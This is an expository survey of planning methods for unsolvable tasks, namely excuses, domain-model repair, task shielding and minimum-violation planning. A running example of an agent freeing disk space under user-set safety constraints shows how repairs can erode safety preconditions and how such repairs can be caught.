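On the full disk, two facts that no action can change stand in the agent's way. No external drive of the user's holds a copy of the photos, and the server does not belong to the user. Let E mean that such a drive holds a copy and W that the server is the user's own. If D and S again mean that the photos are on the disk and on the server, the first two constraints become:

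- C1: D ∨ S ∨ E
- C2: ¬S ∨ W

With the constraints compiled into the actions, the agent can now delete the photos if S or E is true, and upload them if W is true. Both E and W are false at the start. If either one were true, the task would be solvable with all four constraints intact.

If E were true, the agent could clear the cache, delete the photos from the disk and install the package. If W were true, it could do the same after uploading the photos. Each excuse makes a single change, so both are acceptable. Both are also good, because E and W are static facts.

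Suppose each change has a price of 1, α is 100 and every ordinary action costs 1. The excuse with the drive then costs 100 + 3 = 103, and the one with the server costs 100 + 4 = 104. The planner ranks the drive excuse above the server excuse only because its plan is one action shorter.

The agent can turn this excuse into a request: "I can install the package without breaking any of your rules if you first copy the photos to an external drive of your own." The user may well be able to do that in a few minutes, or may remember that an old backup drive already has the photos.

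Until then, the plan that came with the excuse is only hypothetical. If the agent carried it out immediately, it would delete the only copy of the photos. It first has to confirm that the drive holds them, correct its model and plan again.

Safety constraints also require a restriction missing from the 2010 definition, that a change action must not itself create a violation. Compiled constraints block actions that would lead to a violation, but they don't stop a change action from creating one before the plan begins. A planner could therefore return the excuse "if there were already a copy of the photos on the server". This makes S true, so the agent may delete the photos, and the total cost is again 103. But the user's personal files would then be on someone else's server, which breaks C2. The excuse "if the logs and the compiler were already gone" breaks C3 and C4 in the same way.

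An agent that gave the user either excuse would be asking them to break a rule on its behalf. To prevent this, the planner must check the constraints again in the changed initial state. The simple method, which adds every constraint to the goal and to the preconditions of every ordinary action, does this automatically. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb is too weak here because it does not cover logs that are already gone in the changed situation.

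### When the cheapest change is not a realistic one

The prices can only be estimates, as Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge, because the planner cannot make the changes itself. If W had been priced at half of E, the planner would have reported that the goal was achievable if the user owned the server, which is true but not much use to the user.

All changes that make a task solvable are equivalent to a planner until someone assigns them different weights. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could tell which changes were realistic. In one of its domains, a cleaning robot's path is blocked, and removing a chair is reasonable but removing a wall is not. In another, a traveler needs a bus or taxi service that doesn't exist, and starting one is reasonable only between neighboring cities.

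The researchers made tasks unsolvable by deleting between one and four initial facts, then asked language models for the most reasonable fix. GPT-4 made the task solvable in 399 of 564 cases, but only 136 of those fixes were reasonable by the researchers' definition. Choosing from a list was no easier. In the travel domain, GPT-4 was given a list of changes that a search had found were certain to work, and it picked a reasonable one in 63 of 245 cases. Current models may do much better. A planner can check whether any model's proposed change makes the task solvable, but it can check whether the change is realistic only if the formal description of the task contains that information.

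Another option is to let people say in advance which changes are possible. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) takes a list of allowed changes as input and looks for a minimal sequence of them that leads to a task with a desired property. The property is a formula about whole plans, which has to hold for at least one plan in an existential scenario and for every plan in a universal one. With the four constraints as the formula, an existential scenario would be a nearby situation in which a safe plan exists, which is what the user with the full disk needs. The list would include copying the photos to a drive but not changing who owns the server. Someone has to write the list, though, and the method can't suggest a useful change that they leave out.

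Sreedharan and colleagues object that excuses only identify what could change to make a task solvable, and don't explain intuitively why it is unsolvable. The objection seems right for the full disk. If the agent only asks for a drive, the user can't tell that giving up both the logs and the compiler would also have worked. The minimal conflicts contain that information, but the user wouldn't think of adding a drive from reading them. An agent that has computed the excuse and the minimal conflicts can report both.

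### Changing the world or correcting the model

An excuse such as "if a drive held a copy of the photos" may describe a change that somebody could make, or it may mean that the agent's information is wrong and the copy already exists. Researchers on belief change call the first an update and the second a revision. In *On the revision of planning tasks* (2014), Herzig, Menezes and colleagues apply this distinction to unsolvable tasks, treating a change to the initial state as an update and a change to the goal as a revision. When the initial state is completely described, both operations give the same result. When it is incomplete, they argue, changing it may call for revision instead.

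The difference affects what an agent should ask the user first. Answering "Is there already a copy of the photos on a drive?" takes the user less effort than responding to "Please make one", and the answer may show that only the agent's model needs to change.

Herzig and colleagues also measure size differently from the 2010 definition, by counting changed facts. They keep only the states with the smallest count, so an excuse with two changes is rejected whenever another needs only one. Under the 2010 definition, both can be acceptable. In their version of the locked room, the key is inside and the robot is outside, and two excuses tie at one change each: the door is open, or the key is outside. The method can change only the facts in a given set, and they suggest leaving out those that describe the goal. An agent with safety constraints could also leave out the facts that protect the logs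 and the compiler.

They also turn the question of which actions are missing into a question about the initial state. They give each possible action an extra precondition, "this action is available", which is initially false for actions the agent doesn't have. The smallest set of these facts to make true is then the smallest set of actions to add. In the full-disk example, one such action could be copying the photos to a drive. *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, by Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, removes as few variables as possible from the whole task, which is closer to repairing the model than to finding an excuse.

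Göbelbecker later worked on a robot that could explain its own failures. In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues organize the robot's knowledge in three layers: particular facts, commonsense knowledge and diagnostic knowledge. Each layer can modify the ones below it. The robot also verifies its explanations, according to *Video for latest AIJ paper*, a page from the authors' laboratory, L-CAS. This check matters if a faulty sensor reading may have caused the failure.

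Early work on excuses did not cover numerical variables, such as a battery's charge. *Initial Condition Retrieving for Hybrid and Numeric Planning Problems* (Cardellini, Percassi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to numbers. Given a sequence of actions, the method looks for the closest initial values from which those actions would reach the goal. It measures closeness by squared differences and can keep each value within realistic bounds. Suppose the model of the disk stored free space as a number, and the given actions were clearing the cache and installing the package. The closest starting value would be 3 GB free instead of 0. The user would then know how much space to find and could choose where to find it. However, the method needs the sequence of actions as input, so an agent that has found no plan must first get a sequence from another source.

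Pozanco and colleagues find that very few systems combine even two kinds of change, such as changing the initial state and changing the goal, and that most can't compare the benefits of different kinds. A user choosing between buying a drive and losing the logs therefore gets little help from current methods. The survey also describes a use for excuses after the first refusal. Borrajo and Veloso's work on "planning opportunities" identifies fixed facts that would allow a better plan if they changed, and monitors them while the agent acts. An agent that could not install the package could monitor its own excuse in the same way, and plan again when the user plugs in a drive with the photos on it.

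## Repairing a faulty domain model

An excuse changes only the initial situation, so it doesn't help if the model describes the actions wrongly. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, by Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, gives the example of a barman's model that omits one effect, that cleaning a glass makes it clean. Any task that needs the same glass twice is then unsolvable. An excuse could make the glass clean at the start, but the first drink would dirty it again. The remedy is domain repair, which changes the actions until the model behaves as required. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the required behavior.

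### Small edits to actions

An atomic repair adds or removes one fact in an action's preconditions or effects. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of atomic repairs that fixes the model, because a small set preserves most of what the modeler wrote.

Suppose the user of the full disk has plugged in an external drive. The agent has already cleared the cache, so it needs another 3 GB, which is what the photos occupy. D and E again mean that the photos are on the disk and that the drive holds a copy, and F means that the 3 GB are free. Only D is true at the start, and the goal is F. Someone has added an action for copying the photos but forgotten its effect:

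| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the photos to the drive | D | nothing (should be E) | nothing |
| Delete the photos from the disk | D, E | F | D |

The precondition E on deleting comes from C1, the constraint that the photos always exist somewhere. No action makes E true, so the task is unsolvable. Any one of three edits would make it solvable:

- Add E to the effects of copying. This is the correct repair.
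- Remove E from the preconditions of deleting. The agent may then delete the only copy.
- Add F to the effects of copying. According to the model, copying the photos now frees the space they occupy.

Solvability is therefore too weak a target. Choosing the smallest repair doesn't fix this, because all three repairs take one edit. Without a preference for small repairs, the problem is worse. Lin, Grastien and Bercher point out in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* that a repair can always succeed by emptying the preconditions of every action in a plan and adding the goal to the last action's effects.

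### Plans that must work and plans that must not

Lin, Grastien and Bercher test planning models as programmers test code, on cases whose correct result is known. The modeler supplies a positive plan, which is known to work in reality, and the algorithm finds the smallest repair that makes the plan work in the model too. The 2025 version adds negative plans, each of which must fail at a step the modeler marks. Marking the step is realistic if a robot has tried the plan and got stuck there.

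The algorithm keeps a list of requirements of the form "the repair must include at least one of these edits". It repeatedly picks a smallest set of edits that meets every requirement so far (a hitting set) and runs all the test plans in the edited model. If a test fails, the algorithm adds a new requirement. For example, if a step of a positive plan fails because some fact is false, the repair must drop the precondition, make an earlier step add the fact, or stop an earlier step from deleting it.

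For the two actions above, let the positive plan be "copy, then delete" and the negative plan "delete", which must fail at its first step. One possible run is:

1. With no edits, the positive plan fails at the deletion because E is false. The repair must either remove E from the preconditions of deleting or add E to the effects of copying.
2. Both options have one edit. Suppose the algorithm picks the removal. The positive plan now works, but so does the negative one.
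3. This gives a conditional requirement: if the repair removes E from the preconditions of deleting, it must also contain another edit that blocks the deletion at the start.
4. A repair with the removal now needs at least two edits, while adding E to the effects of copying still needs only one. The algorithm picks the addition, both tests pass, and it stops.

The positive plan alone rules out the third edit, since "copy, then delete" would still fail, but it doesn't rule out the removal. Without the negative plan, the algorithm could have stopped at step 2 with a model that lets the agent destroy the photos.

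The negative plan in this example already fails in the faulty model, as it should. Lin and colleagues mainly had in mind negative plans that wrongly succeed there, but the same test also catches a careless repair that would make this plan succeed.

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers inserted errors into 38 standard domains and paired each faulty version with one valid plan, giving 5,460 cases. All but one case took less than half a second. About 73% of the proposed edits undid an inserted error. The remaining edits also made the plan work, so the researchers could not tell from this test that those edits were wrong.

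Negative plans mainly help the algorithm find more of the errors. In the 2025 tests, they raised the share of inserted errors it fixed from about 26% to 44%, on average across the 15 domains. The share of its proposed edits that were correct hardly changed (70% without negative plans, 67% with).

The difference was larger when a precondition was missing. In one test, Lin and colleagues removed "the block is clear" from the preconditions of three Blocksworld actions. For a robot, this condition means that the hand can reach the block unobstructed. Every correct plan still works in the faulty model, so positive plans alone reveal no error for the algorithm to repair. With negative plans, the algorithm restored all the missing preconditions in each of five runs. A missing safety precondition is the same kind of error, and a modeler who tests only whether correct plans work will never notice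 it.

### How hard repair is

When repairs apply to individual actions without variables, deciding whether k edits are enough is NP-complete. This was already known for positive plans, and Lin and colleagues prove it for negative plans alone. Their proof turns a hitting-set problem into a repair problem with a single action. Each element becomes a fact, and each set becomes a task in which exactly the facts outside that set are true. The one-action plan must fail in every task, so the repair must add a precondition from each set.

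If repairs apply to general action descriptions, such as "drive a truck from one place to another", the repair problem is NP-hard and lies in NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed answer of exponential length in exponential time.

With test plans, checking a proposed repair is easier than planning, because a program only has to step through the given plans. If the only requirement were that the task be solvable, each check would itself be a planning problem, and therefore PSPACE-complete.

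### Repairing without any example plan

A user whose task is unsolvable may not have a valid plan to offer. Gragera and colleagues repair actions with missing effects using only the unsolvable task. As with excuses, they extend the task so that an ordinary planner finds the repair. After each action in the plan, the planner may add a new effect to that action before moving on. Every later use of the action can then have the same effect. The final plan reaches the goal and records the edits.

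Each edit carries a penalty, to steer the planner away from cheating. The first new effect for an action has a penalty of 30, and further effects for the same action have much larger ones, which spreads repairs over several actions. Each use of a repaired action adds 5, and making a goal fact true directly adds an extra 150. Deleting facts also carries an extra penalty, because otherwise a planner facing a blocked path might delete the obstacle instead of looking for another path.

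This works well for the two actions with the external drive. Adding E to the effects of copying costs 30 + 5 = 35, while adding F costs 185. The method can't remove a precondition.

Gragera and colleagues deleted between one and four effects in each of 278 tasks from seven domains. A fast search repaired 90% of the tasks within 30 minutes, and an optimal search repaired 55%. The repairs often used the correct fact but added it to the wrong action. In the Childsnack domain with four missing effects, 85% of the fast search's edits involved a correct fact, but only 46% added it to the correct action.

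The results were worst in Goldminer, where every task has a single goal. The deleted effect was usually the one that achieved that goal, so the smallest repair was to add the goal back as an effect, even when other actions were also broken. Gragera and colleagues acknowledge that a repair based on one task may fit only that task. *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, a later paper by Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, studies the case between supplying a complete plan and supplying nothing, in which the modeler provides observed actions.

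### Repair by language models

Planners treat names as arbitrary labels, so "the drive holds a copy" could just as well be "fact 17", but language models can use the meaning of the names to guess what an action should do. In early tests by Caglar and colleagues on missing initial facts, GPT-4 usually made the task solvable, but in most cases its changes were not reasonable.

Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested GPT-4o and 14 models with public weights on 12 of the domains from the 2025 study. One prompt gave the model only the faulty domain, and the other added the positive and negative plans. The F₁ score in the table combines the share of proposed edits that were correct with the share of errors fixed, and a perfect score is 1.

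| Method | Saw the test plans | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set search | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 0.38 | 27% |
| GLM 5.2, high effort | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, high effort | Yes | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, highest effort | No | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, highest effort | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models came much closer to the original domains than the search did, and they have improved quickly. At default effort and without the test plans, the best F₁ was 0.53 for models released in 2025 and 0.85 for those released in 2026. But the search passes every test by construction, while none of the language models passed them all. On the Thoughtful domain, GLM 5.2 without the plans and DeepSeek V4 Pro with them each passed only 6% of the tests.

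The scores may also overstate the models' ability. The domains are public, so a model may have memorized the correct version from its training data. Each model had only one run per domain, and Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. They recommend having a language model rank the possible edits and a symbolic program guarantee that the tests pass. That seems right for safety preconditions too, because an unsafe edit needs to be impossible, not just unlikely. A language model may well recognize why deleting photos should require a backup, but the study didn't measure this.

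### When the obstacle is a safety rule

Repair methods assume that the model is wrong. Gragera and colleagues explicitly suppose that there is a correct, solvable version of the unsolvable task. This is true of the example with the forgotten effect, but not of the original full-disk example, which has no drive and four constraints that the user intended. The model of that task is already correct, so an algorithm that "repairs" it would make it false.

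Suppose someone applies the missing-effect method to the original task with the constraints already compiled in, and the model uses plain yes-or-no facts. One of the lowest-cost repairs, at 35, adds "there is a copy of the photos on the server" to the effects of clearing the cache. Deleting the photos still has its precondition, but clearing the cache now satisfies it in the model. The agent would clear the cache, delete the only copy of the photos and install the package.

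A repair algorithm can easily edit compiled safety constraints because such constraints have the same form as any other precondition. The algorithm treats "deleting the photos requires another copy" the same way as "installing the package requires 4 GB". If anything, it is more likely to edit a safety precondition, since these often block an action that is physically possible and leads straight to the goal.

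An engineer who judges repairs by whether the resulting plans run will catch only one of the two kinds of mistake. If a repair wrongly removes the need for 4 GB, the installation fails, which exposes the error. But a plan still succeeds after a repair wrongly removes the need for a backup, so the engineer may count that repair as an improvement.

The same problem affects positive plans taken from logs, because a positive plan must be acceptable as well as possible. If an agent once deleted photos without a backup, using that plan as a positive plan would force the algorithm to remove the backup precondition.

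### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to forbid any edit that removes a safety precondition. In the two-action example, the only remaining edit that makes the positive plan work is the correct one. Lin, Grastien and Bercher planned an interactive tool in which users could forbid individual edits. If no allowed edit can fix a failing test, the program can report that the positive plan contradicts a protected rule, and a person can decide which of them is wrong.

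Protecting the preconditions that come from constraints requires knowing which ones they are, and compilation erases that information unless the compiler labels them. It is cleaner to keep the constraints in a separate file, repair the actions without them, and then compile the constraints back in. In the cache example, recompiling would catch the false effect, because C2 forbids clearing the cache if doing so creates a copy on the server.

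A repair can also change an action's effects in the model, so protecting preconditions isn't enough. Suppose a repair edits the action that deletes the photos so that they remain on the disk. In the model, the action still frees 3 GB but no longer puts C1 at risk, so the compiler adds no precondition. A planner could then produce a plan that satisfies every constraint in the model but destroys the photos in reality. The protected list therefore also has to cover effects on any fact that a safety constraint mentions. Adding such an effect, for example "the drive now holds a copy", may be a correct repair, but it needs evidence that the action really has that effect.

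Forbidden plans are useful as tests because the user can write one without understanding the model, but each covers only a single sequence of actions. Suppose a repair removes the backup precondition from the delete action and adds the precondition "the cache is gone". The forbidden plan "delete the photos" still fails at the start, and a positive plan that clears the cache, copies the photos and deletes them works. But "clear the cache, delete the photos" also works, even though the photos have no backup. In the example, the search returns the correct repair because it is smaller. If the correct repair needed three edits, the search could return this two-edit repair instead.

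In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati suggest repairing a domain model so that a given rule holds in every reachable state, for example that two facts are never true together. They knew of no method that could make even this simple kind of rule hold by changing the actions.

Human review is practical because repairs are small. Lin, Grastien and Bercher expect the modeler to accept or reject each edit, though they note that a modeler can say which repair is preferable but not prove that it is correct. A bare list of edits is easy to misread, particularly if the reviewer has to work out what an extra effect makes possible, so it would help to show a consequence of each edit too. A planner can search for a plan that works after the edit but not before, which is close to how Lin and colleagues generated their test plans. In the example, most reviewers could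 easily distinguish the unsafe edit, which allows the plan "delete the photos" with no copying step, from the correct edit, which allows "copy, then delete".

A reviewer may also decide that a safety precondition matches what the user intended but is stricter than necessary. Changing it would relax a constraint rather than correct the model, so that decision belongs to the user.

### Making a bad outcome unreachable

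*Planning Task Shielding* reverses the aim of repair. The goal describes a state that must never occur, so the existence of a plan means the model has a flaw. The algorithm looks for the fewest edits that leave no plan. It can add preconditions, make actions delete more facts, or make them add fewer. In ordinary STRIPS tasks, none of these edits can create a new plan.

The paper's example is an office workflow with three actions: submitting an application, escalating it because of concerns about the client, and approving it directly. No application should be both escalated and approved, but a planner can do both by submitting, escalating and then approving. One fix is to allow direct approval only if the client is safe. Another is to remove "escalated" from the effects of escalation, which leaves an escalation step that does nothing. Each fix takes a single edit.

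The researchers compared three approaches on 90 tasks, with 30 minutes per task:

- The first lists the plans that reach the bad state and computes the fewest edits that block all of them. With up to 100 plans per task, it succeeded on 49 tasks. It failed on many others because blocking the listed plans left different ones open.
- The second tries combinations of edits and calls a planner after each change. Its best version succeeded on 43 tasks.
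- The third picks the goal fact that the fewest actions can make true, and removes it from the effects of all of them. It succeeded on all 90 tasks and was the fastest, but on the synthetic tasks it used about 48% more edits than necessary.

The third approach suits a workflow, where the model is a set of rules that the office can rewrite. It would be useless for the disk, because removing an effect from the model doesn't change what the delete command does. An agent can refrain from an action but can't choose its effects, so only added preconditions work as safeguards in a model of the outside world. Shielding such a model should therefore allow no other edits.

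Added preconditions can be too restrictive. In Blocksworld, some solutions required block d to be on top of itself, which can never be true, so no plan could use the action again. The definition of shielding allows this because it requires only that the bad state become unreachable, not that useful plans remain possible. Disabling every action therefore satisfies a shielding algorithm, just as deleting all preconditions satisfies a repair algorithm whose only target is solvability.

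The two methods could correct each other. After each repair, a planner can take "no copy of the photos exists" as its goal and look for a plan in the repaired model. If it finds one, that plan is added to the forbidden plans and the repair starts again. If it proves that there is none, that rules out plans of any length in the repaired model. For example, if the precondition is that the cache must be gone, the planner would find "clear the cache, delete the photos", which the original test missed. The check still depends on the model's effects being true, so those effects still need to be protected.

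## Relaxing a constraint by as little as possible

Suppose the model of the full disk is right, the user has no external drive, and someone authorized to break a safety constraint is willing to consider it. The agent can then work out which violations would make the installation possible and how large each would have to be.

### Switches and prices

Each constraint the user is willing to relax gets a penalty and a switch, which is a new fact that is false at the start. An extra action turns the switch on and adds the penalty to the plan's total. The compiler adds "or the switch is on" to every precondition that comes from the constraint. If w₁ and w₃ are the switches for C1 and C3, the precondition for deleting the logs changes from "false" to w₃, and the precondition for deleting the photos changes from S (the server has a copy) to S ∨ w₁. A constraint without a switch stays hard, so no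 plan can violate it.

A cost-optimal planner then chooses which switches to turn on. As in the search for excuses, it multiplies the penalties by a large number and makes these changes before the first ordinary action. The plan therefore begins with a list of the constraints it breaks, and a person can reject that list before the agent acts.

Suppose the user prices C1 at 50, C2 at 20, and C3 and C4 at 5 each. The planner has to switch off a whole correction set, so these are the options:

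| Constraints dropped | Price | Price if C3 costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| C3 and C4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| C2 | 20 | 20 |
| C1 | 50 | 50 |

With the original penalties, the planner drops C3 and C4 for a total penalty of 10, and the agent deletes the cache, the logs and the compiler. If the user raises the penalty for C3 to 20, dropping C2 has the lowest total penalty, and the agent uploads the photos and deletes them from the disk instead. The choice changes when the penalty for C3 passes 15.

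To list the other options, the agent can forbid the combination it just found and run the planner again. With the original penalties, the second run drops C2, the third drops C1, and the fourth proves that nothing else would work. Each switch can double the number of states, so this takes longer when more constraints can be relaxed.

A high penalty protects a constraint less than making it hard. If the user made C2 hard and gave C3 a penalty of 60, the planner would drop C1, at a penalty of 50, and delete the only copy of the photos, because the alternative would carry a penalty of 65. A constraint that the user would never give up should have no switch that lets the planner drop it.

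### Dropping, weakening and brief violations

A switch drops a constraint entirely. Once the planner has incurred the penalty for dropping C3, the agent may delete all the logs, even if it needs the space from only a few. A constraint can also be relaxed in two milder ways.

One way to relax a constraint is to weaken its bound, for example from "all the logs stay" to "at least 0.5 GB of logs stay". This doesn't help in the full-disk example, because an agent that keeps the photos must delete all 2 GB of logs. If the package needed only 3.5 GB, deleting 1.5 GB of logs would be enough. The user could set a penalty for each gigabyte deleted, or the model could have one switch for each half gigabyte.

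The other way to relax a constraint is to violate it for a limited time. Suppose the package needed 4 GB during installation but only 1 GB afterward. The agent could upload the photos, delete them from the disk, install the package, download the photos again and delete the copy on the server. This would violate C2 for perhaps an hour. A temporary violation is smaller than a permanent one only if the harm ends when the violation does, and someone might copy the photos during that hour and keep them. Some violations, such as deleting the only copy of something, cannot be temporary.

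### Removing the fewest obstacles

In *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, Hauser (2013) studied how to drop constraints in robot motion planning. The task is to find a smallest set of obstacles to remove so that a path from the start to the goal avoids all the others. The obstacles may be objects that the robot could move or, in an example from *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem*, doors that it could open if necessary.

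The problem is hard because an obstacle counts only once, however often the path crosses it. *Tradeoffs in the Computation of Minimum Constraint Removal Paths for Manipulation Planning* (Krontiris and Bekris, 2017) gives an example with two routes to a point v. One crosses obstacle 1, and the other crosses obstacles 2 and 3. Every route from v to the goal crosses 2 and 3. A greedy search keeps only the route to v with the fewest obstacles, so its full path crosses all three. The other route to v leads to a path that crosses only two, because obstacles 2 and 3 don't count again after v.

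An exact search therefore has to store the set of obstacles crossed so far as well as the robot's position. It can discard a route to v only if another route to v crosses a subset of the same obstacles. A planner with switches also stores this set, because the switches are part of its state.

Hauser proved that the problem is NP-hard even on a finite graph. His planner samples configurations to build a graph, solves the problem on that graph and keeps refining it. The probability that it has found the smallest set approaches 1 the longer it runs. He demonstrated it on explaining failures to people, planning under uncertainty and rearranging movable objects. *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) gives a polynomial-time result for an easier case, in which the obstacles lie in the plane, each is in one piece without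 holes, and fewer than (n + 1)/3 of the n obstacles must be removed.

The same three researchers have since developed a faster approximate method, described in *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2026). The method searches outward from the start and the goal at the same time and collects the obstacles that both searches meet. Once removing these would open a path, it looks for a smaller set among them that would also open one. The table shows the number of obstacles removed and the search time for three of their six tests.

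| Test | Exact search | New method | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular robot (second of four scenes) | 5 in 212 s | 5 in 62 s | 27 in 0.6 s |
| L-shaped robot | 16 in 1,129 s | 21 in 272 s | 30 in 0.3 s |
| Robot arm reaching into clutter | 2 in 904 s | 2 in 27 s | 7 in 0.6 s |

Krontiris and Bekris found that greedy search often removes no more obstacles than exact search, so the quality of greedy search seems to depend heavily on the scene. If the obstacles stood for safety constraints, the greedy answer in the first row would break more than five times as many constraints as necessary.

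Thomas and colleagues give every removal the same penalty. That may be reasonable for objects on a shelf, but the keep-out area around a robot's operator would have to be a fixed obstacle, or at least have a much higher penalty than a chair. In *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning*, Hauser (2013) weakens constraints instead of dropping them. His planner looks for a path that requires moving the obstacles as little as possible, and it handled up to a hundred obstacles.

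### Breaking the rules of the road

Many safety rules concern a robot's behavior over time. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each rule has a reward, and the planner looks for the behavior that satisfies the rules with the highest total reward.

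A simple program would test every subset of the rules, which takes up to 2ⁿ searches for n rules. Tůmová and colleagues instead build one automaton that accepts any behavior and whose weights record the rewards for the rules that the behavior satisfies. They combine it with the model of the robot and search the result once. The running time is only slightly worse than linear in the size of the combined model, but that size can grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

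The example is a simulated military rescue with two drones and a ground vehicle. The planner earns 10 for each of the three captured units it brings back and 1 for each robot vehicle. No plan can satisfy every rule. In the best plan, the vehicles rescue two of the units and sacrifice one drone. Rescuing the units is the goal and a safety rule protects the drone, but the planner adds the rewards for both on one scale, so with different rewards it would have abandoned the rescue to save the drone.

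This method counts a rule as either satisfied or broken, so a car that has strayed onto the wrong side of the road once gains nothing by returning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) also measures how long each violation lasts, building on *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013). The "level of unsafety" for a rule is the shortest total duration that must be cut from a trajectory for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. Among all trajectories that reach the goal, the planner picks one with the lowest level of unsafety, using travel time only to break ties.

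In the simulations, a car had to drive past obstacles in its lane. The planner put staying off the sidewalk first and not crossing solid lines second. The lowest level had two weighted rules, with a weight of 1 for each unit of time in the wrong direction and 10 for each crossing of a dotted line. Ranking the levels strictly, instead of weighting all the rules, means that no reduction in violations of a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one.

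The planner improves its answer as it runs, so stopping early can lead to unnecessary violations. In one test, the best trajectory after 60 seconds had a level of unsafety of 28.3. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a long detour with a level of 1.6. Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the program on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore, where it moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car. In all of these tests, the planner rejected every path through an obstacle, so the level of unsafety did not include collisions.

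*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a more recent design, which runs the minimum-violation planner only after an ordinary planner fails to find a trajectory that satisfies every rule. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated checker approve the resulting maneuver. However, if the ordinary planner failed only because it ran out of time, the vehicle may break a rule even though a compliant trajectory exists.

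### Extending deadlines

Deadlines are easy to weaken gradually, because the length of an extension measures how much the deadline has been weakened. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016) describes a language for tasks such as "stay at A for one minute, within the first two minutes". Relaxing a formula means adding an extension τᵢ to each deadline and finding the smallest extensions that let a robot complete the task. The paper measures their overall size by the longest one, max τᵢ, while *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) uses the sum.

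Minimizing the largest violation and minimizing the total violation can lead to different plans. If a robot can finish either one job 4 minutes late or two jobs 3 minutes late each, the first option has the smaller total (4 minutes rather than 6), but the second has the smaller maximum (3 minutes rather than 4). "As little as possible" is therefore ambiguous until someone chooses a measure.

Yu and Williams (2013), in *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Through Generalized Conflict Learning*, look for the best relaxation when the user also has choices to make, such as where to eat. Their algorithm, Best-first Conflict-Directed Relaxation, learns from each conflict it finds. Suppose a driver has booked a shared car for 120 minutes and wants at least 60 minutes at a shop and 40 at a restaurant. Driving takes 45 minutes. The total is 145 minutes, so the plan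 is 25 minutes too long. This gives an inequality that every solution with this restaurant must satisfy:

(extra booking time) + (time cut from the shop) + (time cut from the restaurant) ≥ 25

If each minute cut from the shopping has a penalty of 1 and the other two have higher penalties, shortening the shopping by 25 minutes satisfies the inequality with the lowest total penalty. The program can also avoid the conflict by changing a choice. Suppose a nearer restaurant reduces the driving to 30 minutes, and the driver assigns a penalty of 5 to eating there. The plan is then only 10 minutes too long, and the total penalty is 5 + 10 = 15 instead of 25. The search always continues from the candidate with the lowest penalty, checks it for further conflicts and adds any it finds to its list, so it never revisits a combination already found to be impossible.

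In the full-disk example, a minimal conflict shows that the agent must drop at least one of its constraints. The inequality also shows how much the agent must relax the constraints in total. Yu and Williams tested the algorithm on car-sharing problems and report substantially better performance and solutions than earlier conflict-directed methods.

People can't always accept a delay, though. *Resolving Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives* points this out for travel planning and also considers options similar to the ones the user asked for. A program that does this might suggest a restaurant the driver never listed.

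### Giving up part of the goal

The agent can also keep every safety constraint and achieve less. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes how NASA often has more goals for a telescope or a Mars rover than time and resources allow. The goals differ in value, and the planner has to choose which to pursue. Planners at the time took one fixed set of goals and reported failure unless they could achieve all of them.

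In a common version of the problem, the planner maximizes the total value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) presents three planners for this version, one that uses integer programming and two that use heuristics. The heuristic planners found plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

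This helps on the full disk if the package can be installed in parts. If the program takes 1 GB and its optional sample data takes 3 GB, the agent can clear the cache and install only the program without breaking any constraint.

The goal should have a value even if the package has no parts, because a planner that has switches only for constraints will drop any of them, however important, to reach the goal. Giving the goal a switch too lets the planner give up the goal instead. The lowest penalty for the violations needed to install the package is 10, so the planner leaves it uninstalled if the user values it at 8, and drops C3 and C4 to install it if the user values it at 12.

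### What happens when the prices are wrong

All these methods need someone to assign numbers to violations, even if only by treating them all as equal. Small errors in these numbers can change which plan is chosen. Reyes Castro and colleagues set the weight for crossing a dotted line to 10 by hand. With that weight, the level of unsafety was 84.1 for staying on the wrong side of the road past two obstacles and 87.4 for returning to the right lane between them. The first route probably crosses the line twice and the second four times. If so, a weight of 8 would have given 80.1 and 79.4, and the car would have returned to the right lane between the obstacles.

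People may also find it hard to supply the right numbers. Yu, Fang and Williams, in *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation*, argue that people assess risk poorly in large, complex real-world problems. Their system relaxes limits on the probability of failure and helps operators see where the risk comes from.

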